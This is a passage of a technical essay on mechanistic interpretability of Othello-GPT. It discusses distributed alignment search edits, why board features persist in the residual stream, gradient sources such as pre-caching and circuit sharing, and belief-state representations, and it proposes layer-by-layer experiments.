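Suppose that two inputs differ by Δ along v_c and not at all along v_d. They then differ by Δ/√2 along v, so swapping that component adds

(Δ/√2)v = ½Δv_c + ½Δv_d.

The change along v_c has no effect, but the change along v_d gives the dormant direction an unusual value, which alters the output. The swap makes it look as if the model uses v, although neither part explains the model's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues add that one can also describe this as two directions that both carry the feature and whose effects normally cancel.

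Makelov et al. used distributed alignment search (DAS) on a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They found a direction for the order of the names inside an MLP layer, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem. That should hold at layer 7 of Othello-GPT, where most directions can affect block 8 in some way. But after layer 8, the unembedding ignores most dimensions, so many directions have no effect on the output.

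Emneby and colleagues try to limit this risk in Llama by swapping only values that occur naturally. However, the swap in the example above also uses a natural value along v, and only its combination with the rest of the activation is unnatural. The agreement between their methods is a better safeguard, because the ridge probes point within 30 degrees of the DAS directions even though the effects of edits influenced only the choice of λ and not the probes' training.

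Swapping along v_c or v_d alone does nothing, because the output doesn't depend on v_c and the two inputs don't differ along v_d. So another check is whether the part of a direction that affects the output also varies with the feature in ordinary runs, as it should if the model uses that direction.

### Running the search at every layer

A layer-by-layer DAS experiment on Othello-GPT could distinguish between these explanations. For each square and layer, an experimenter would take pairs of games in which the square has different owners, then swap the activations' components along a candidate direction at the last position. DAS would adjust the direction until the model predicts the moves that would be legal on the first game's board if only that disc were changed.

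The final score should come from games that the search did not use, with different discs around the edited square. Otherwise, the search could find an edit that only raises the scores of moves that often become legal in the training games. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much disruption any edit causes. Swapping between games in which the square has the same owner should leave the legal moves unchanged.

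Layer 8 is a useful baseline because no block follows it. The success of an edit there on new boards shows how much an edit can achieve without further computation. An edit at layer 7 has to do clearly better to show that block 8 can respond to the board. The experimenter should also retest the direction found at layer 6 at layer 7. The table assumes that the probe edit fails at layer 7, as in the original experiment.

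| Explanation | DAS edit at layer 7 on new boards | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Block 8 no longer uses the board | No better than at layer 8 | DAS still works at layer 6 |
| The probe found a direction good only for reading | Works | The layer-6 DAS direction also works at layer 7 |
| The model re-encoded the board for block 8 | Works | The layer-6 DAS direction fails at layer 7 |
| The search found a dormant pathway | Works | The part that changes the moves doesn't vary with the owner in ordinary games |

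If DAS fails at layer 7, one direction per square may be too few, so the experimenter should repeat the search with several before concluding that block 8 does not read the board. The experimenter should also check that the same settings succeed at layer 6, because if the search fails there too, the failure at layer 7 would be uninformative.

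## Why would a feature stay readable after it stops affecting the prediction?

The simplest reason is that nothing removes the feature. Every block adds to the residual stream, so whatever one block writes stays in the sum until a later block writes its opposite. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream's dimensions to memory and notes that information in them persists unless a layer deletes it.

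Training gives the last block little reason to delete a feature that the unembedding ignores. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let y be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the logits is p − y, so the gradient along a direction v in the final vector is

(Uv)·(p − y).

If Uv is zero, this gradient is zero whatever the correct token is, and shrinking the component along v would not improve any prediction. Layer normalisation creates a slight pressure to remove leftover information, because that information shrinks all the logits, but larger weights in U can offset this. Deleting the Othello board would also require a block to read the state of all 64 squares and write the negative of each.

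### Leftovers and deletions

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task that produces such leftovers. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The model computes sin(10xₙ) in the first block. The value never helps at position n, but it may help at the next ten positions, since later positions apparently just collect the stored values and add them up. After the second block, the activations at position n still correlate with sin(10xₙ), although the answer at n doesn't depend on it and no attention layer follows to pass it on. Wu and colleagues describe such terms as left over from earlier layers and "cleaned up only by the output unembedding". They didn't edit these terms,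 but the task's rule guarantees that a perfect answer doesn't need them.

Models do sometimes delete information, however. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output b of one attention head in the first block of a four-layer language model. At each later point, they measured how much of it the stream z still contained:

(z·b) / |b|².

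The ratio typically stayed near 1 until the end of the second block, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to b, together removing about 91 per cent of it. When the researchers hid b from these heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to b itself.

This model's stream has 512 dimensions, as Othello-GPT's does, so width alone doesn't determine whether a model deletes things. A more likely difference is that b, if left in the stream, would have acted through the unembedding to raise the scores of certain tokens, such as "bottom" and "State", whatever the text was about. The gradient above is then not zero, and training favours removing b. The board in the last layer of Othello-GPT barely affects the logits, so this pressure is mostly absent. Janiak and colleagues suggest a different reason for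 removal, which is to free space for later blocks, and they studied only one head in one model.

### Three ways to learn a feature

A feature can stay readable because it persists in the residual stream, but that doesn't explain why the model computes it. At most points in an Othello game, some discs don't affect which moves are legal next, yet probes can also read which player owns them. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace the training signal that produces such features. They call a feature useless if a model could predict the next token perfectly without computing it.

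The analysis takes the vector at one layer and one position i, and splits the training gradient according to its route to the weights. In the table, Lⱼ is the loss for the prediction made at position j, and L̃ⱼ is the same loss when the gradient can't pass through the chosen vector.

| Source | Gradient | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̃ᵢ | Features that help to predict the token right after position i |
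| Pre-caching | Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̃ⱼ) over all j ≠ i | Features that later positions read from position i through attention |
| Circuit sharing | Σ ∇L̃ⱼ over all j | Features that are useful elsewhere, since every position uses the same weights |

The three sources add up to the full gradient. The term "pre-caching" comes from Wu and colleagues, and the sines their transformer stores are an example of it.

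Suppose a disc in the corner of the Othello board doesn't currently affect which moves are legal. Representing its owner then doesn't help predict the next move, so the direct source can't explain why the model represents it. Pre-caching can explain it if attention at a later position retrieves the owner from this one. Circuit sharing can explain it because a disc in that corner determines whether some move is legal at another point or in another game, and the weights that compute its owner there also run here.

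### Testing the sources on a counting task

Rofin and colleagues first tried their method on a small task called Majority. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. Ten more tokens follow, each drawn from the most frequent ones in the first half. Knowing which token is most frequent so far doesn't help the model predict the rest of the first half, because those tokens are random. It becomes useful at the tenth token, where the model has to predict the first token of the second half.

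The experiment used two-layer transformers trained in four ways. Stopping the gradient of each prediction from reaching activations at other positions, which Wu and colleagues call myopic training, switches off pre-caching. Using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence switches off circuit sharing. The experiment was repeated on a harder task, Conditioned Majority, in which the second half repeats the token that most often followed an "A" in the first half. This task requires one block to mark the tokens that come after an "A" and another to count them. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten training runs.

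| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| No circuit sharing | 100% | 100% |
| No pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Neither | 96% | 76% |

In Majority, a probe after the first block read the current leader least reliably with both sources switched off. Restoring either one made the probe more reliable. All four versions of the model learned the task, so the weak representation in the random half isn't simply due to a failure to learn. In ordinary training, circuit sharing produced most of this feature's signal in the random half.

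In Conditioned Majority, the two-step circuit can't develop without pre-caching, because the mark "the previous token was A" doesn't help with the prediction at any position in the first half.

### Squares that don't matter for the next move

Rofin and colleagues call an Othello disc useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream on random games. Linear probes decoded useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

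To find out where each representation came from, they trained the model twice. The first run gave them a finished model and a probe direction w for each square. The second run repeated the first exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At each step they measured the mismatch

½(w·z − w·z*)²,

where z is the vector in the model so far and z* the vector in the finished model. The influence of a source is the amount by which its share of the weight update reduces this mismatch, summed over training. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

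| Source | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct source clearly helps the model represent useful discs, but its effect on useless ones is indistinguishable from zero. The other two sources have a positive effect on useless discs, which explains why probes can still read them. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, circuit sharing accounts for almost 90% of the total effect on useless discs.

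That share partly reflects how the method sorts the gradient. When a later position reads a stored feature from position 20, the resulting signal counts as pre-caching for position 20 but as circuit sharing for position 24, because it doesn't pass through the vector at 24. With 60 positions, the method therefore labels most pre-caching as circuit sharing. This may be why switching off pre-caching does far more damage than the small interval would lead one to expect. The Othello model without pre-caching trained unstably, never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and represented the board much less clearly.

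The evidence has other limits. The intervals come from one training run, so they can't reflect differences between runs. To save computation, the researchers measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move, and they describe the results for individual positions as noisy. Pre-caching also has no clear effect on useful discs, which is odd because later positions should need information about who owns those discs too.

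Rofin and colleagues think that the gap widens with depth because the deepest layers depend more on the direct source. It could also widen because the model has computed the legal moves by then. Changing the owner of a useful disc changes the legal moves, so a probe near the output could partly infer the owner from them. The legal moves provide no such evidence about a useless disc if the rest of the board is known. Testing whether the gap still widens when the probe can't use the directions that the unembedding reads would help separate the two explanations.

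In the full-size Othello-GPT, any such gap must be small, because probes still classify 99.5 per cent of squares correctly at layer 8. Even if half of the 34 discs on an average board were useless and every error fell on one of them, the probes would still classify about 98 per cent of the useless discs correctly.

### Who could read the board near the output?

Attention in each block reads the previous layer's output. This limits how far into the network a feature can help later positions, as the table shows for the last three layers of Othello-GPT.

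| Output of | What can read it at the same position | What can read it at later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | Blocks 7 and 8, unembedding | Attention in blocks 7 and 8 |
| Layer 7 | Block 8, unembedding | Attention in block 8 |
| Layer 8 | Unembedding | Nothing |

At layer 8, the pre-caching term is exactly zero because no other prediction depends on the vector there, so Lⱼ and L̃ⱼ are the same for every other position. Pre-caching can therefore be a reason to represent the board in the middle layers, but not in the output of the last layer.

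Circuit sharing can't explain this either if the unembedding doesn't read the board's directions, because the unembedding is the same matrix at every position, and a direction it doesn't read at one position is useless at all of them. Shared weights can explain why the earlier blocks write the whole board at every position, including the discs that don't matter there. Persistence then carries the board to layer 8. A board that the model wrote in the middle layers for later positions to use would reach layer 8 in the same way, as the sines did in the task by Wu and colleagues.

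If this account is right, block 8 should do little to improve the board representation, because training would not reward it. Probe accuracy is flat from layer 6 onwards, although it has almost no room left to rise.

Layer 7 is different because attention in block 8 can still read it from later positions. Hazineh and colleagues measured only the next move after each edit, so their layer 7 result doesn't show whether the board there helps predict later moves. It might, since they count about a quarter of the attention heads in block 8 as attending to the opponent's moves, including earlier ones. An experimenter could test this by editing the board at layer 7 at one position, letting the game continue, and checking whether the predictions several moves later change.

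Rofin and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained language model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time at a single position, at the layer they number 15, and computed

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction),

where each change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the later predictions cover a window of about ten tokens. Among the roughly 14,600 features with a noticeable effect, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. The highest value belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in program code. Anyone who measured only the next token would have called that feature inert.

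### When state information does fade

A feature doesn't always stay readable until the end of the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained four-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on two hidden Markov processes, then used linear regression to look for the belief state.

In the first process, Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions. The regression recovered the beliefs well from individual layers, including the last.

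The second process, called Random-Random-XOR, repeats a cycle of three tokens. The first two are random bits, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who joins at an unknown point can hold 36 different beliefs while working out the position in the cycle. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. For example, an observer who knows that the cycle is about to start expects 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so does one who knows that the first random bit has just appeared. But for the first observer the token after next is another random bit, while for the second it is determined by the two bits before it.

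In this model, regression did not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the last. Shai and colleagues recovered them only after joining the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the model represents more about the process than it needs to predict the next token.

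No single layer holds the complete belief, even in the middle of the network. But some information must become harder to read on the way to the output. A linear probe on all the layers adds up linear readings from each one, so if every reading available from the earlier layers were still available from the last one, a probe on the last layer alone would work just as well.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the joint probe has several times as many inputs, and Shai and colleagues describe cross-validation only for Mess3. An unpenalised regression can also detect very faint signals, as the previous section showed for a similar model, so its failure on the last layer is stronger evidence that the information isn't linearly readable there. The last layer may still encode it non-linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without representing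 the beliefs linearly.

Their explanation for the difference between the two processes fits the table of readers above. The model has to keep beliefs distinct if they lead to different predictions later, but it doesn't have to do so in the last layer, which later positions can't read. Two beliefs with the same next-token prediction can therefore merge before the unembedding.

### Why does the Othello board last longer?

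By the same reasoning, the Othello board could become less readable. Shai and colleagues note that in a game such as Othello the board determines which moves can follow, so the boards serve as belief states. Many different boards have the same legal moves, and the model could merge them in the last layer without making its next prediction worse. The lower accuracy for useless discs in Rofin and colleagues' model may reflect mild merging, although a growing gap could also mean that the useful discs become easier to read. The full-size model loses almost no information about the board.

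Lack of space doesn't explain the contrast. A belief about five hidden states takes only four numbers, which should fit easily into 64 dimensions, whereas the board takes up a much larger part of Othello-GPT's residual stream.

A better explanation may be that blocks can obscure a feature without deleting it. Suppose block 1 writes a number a along some direction, and block 3 writes another number b along the same direction. The last layer then contains only a + b, and no probe can separate them there. A probe with access to all the layers can read a after block 1 and subtract it from a + b to get b. Nobody has checked whether parts of the belief overlap like this in the Random-Random-XOR model. If they do, the beliefs would be readable from all the layers together but not from the last one alone.

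In Othello-GPT, the representation of the board is nearly complete in a single layer by layer 6, so only two blocks remain that could overwrite it. The last blocks may also write mostly along the directions that the unembedding reads, leaving other directions unchanged.

Some features in a network can fade while others stay readable. In the Sudoku model, Kniazev and Fijalkow found that probes could perfectly read which digits were still possible in each cell at layers 4 to 6, but did worse in the last layer. Probes for the digits in each row, column and box showed no such drop. Editing the row, column and box features still changes the prediction late in the network, so these features may stay readable because the model still uses them.

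An experimenter could easily test whether the Othello board survives through simple persistence by applying Janiak and colleagues' ratio, at layers 7 and 8, to the part of the layer-6 vector that represents the board. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the last two blocks leave this representation in place. A low ratio would mean that they replace it with a new one, which would be hard to explain if nothing used the new representation.
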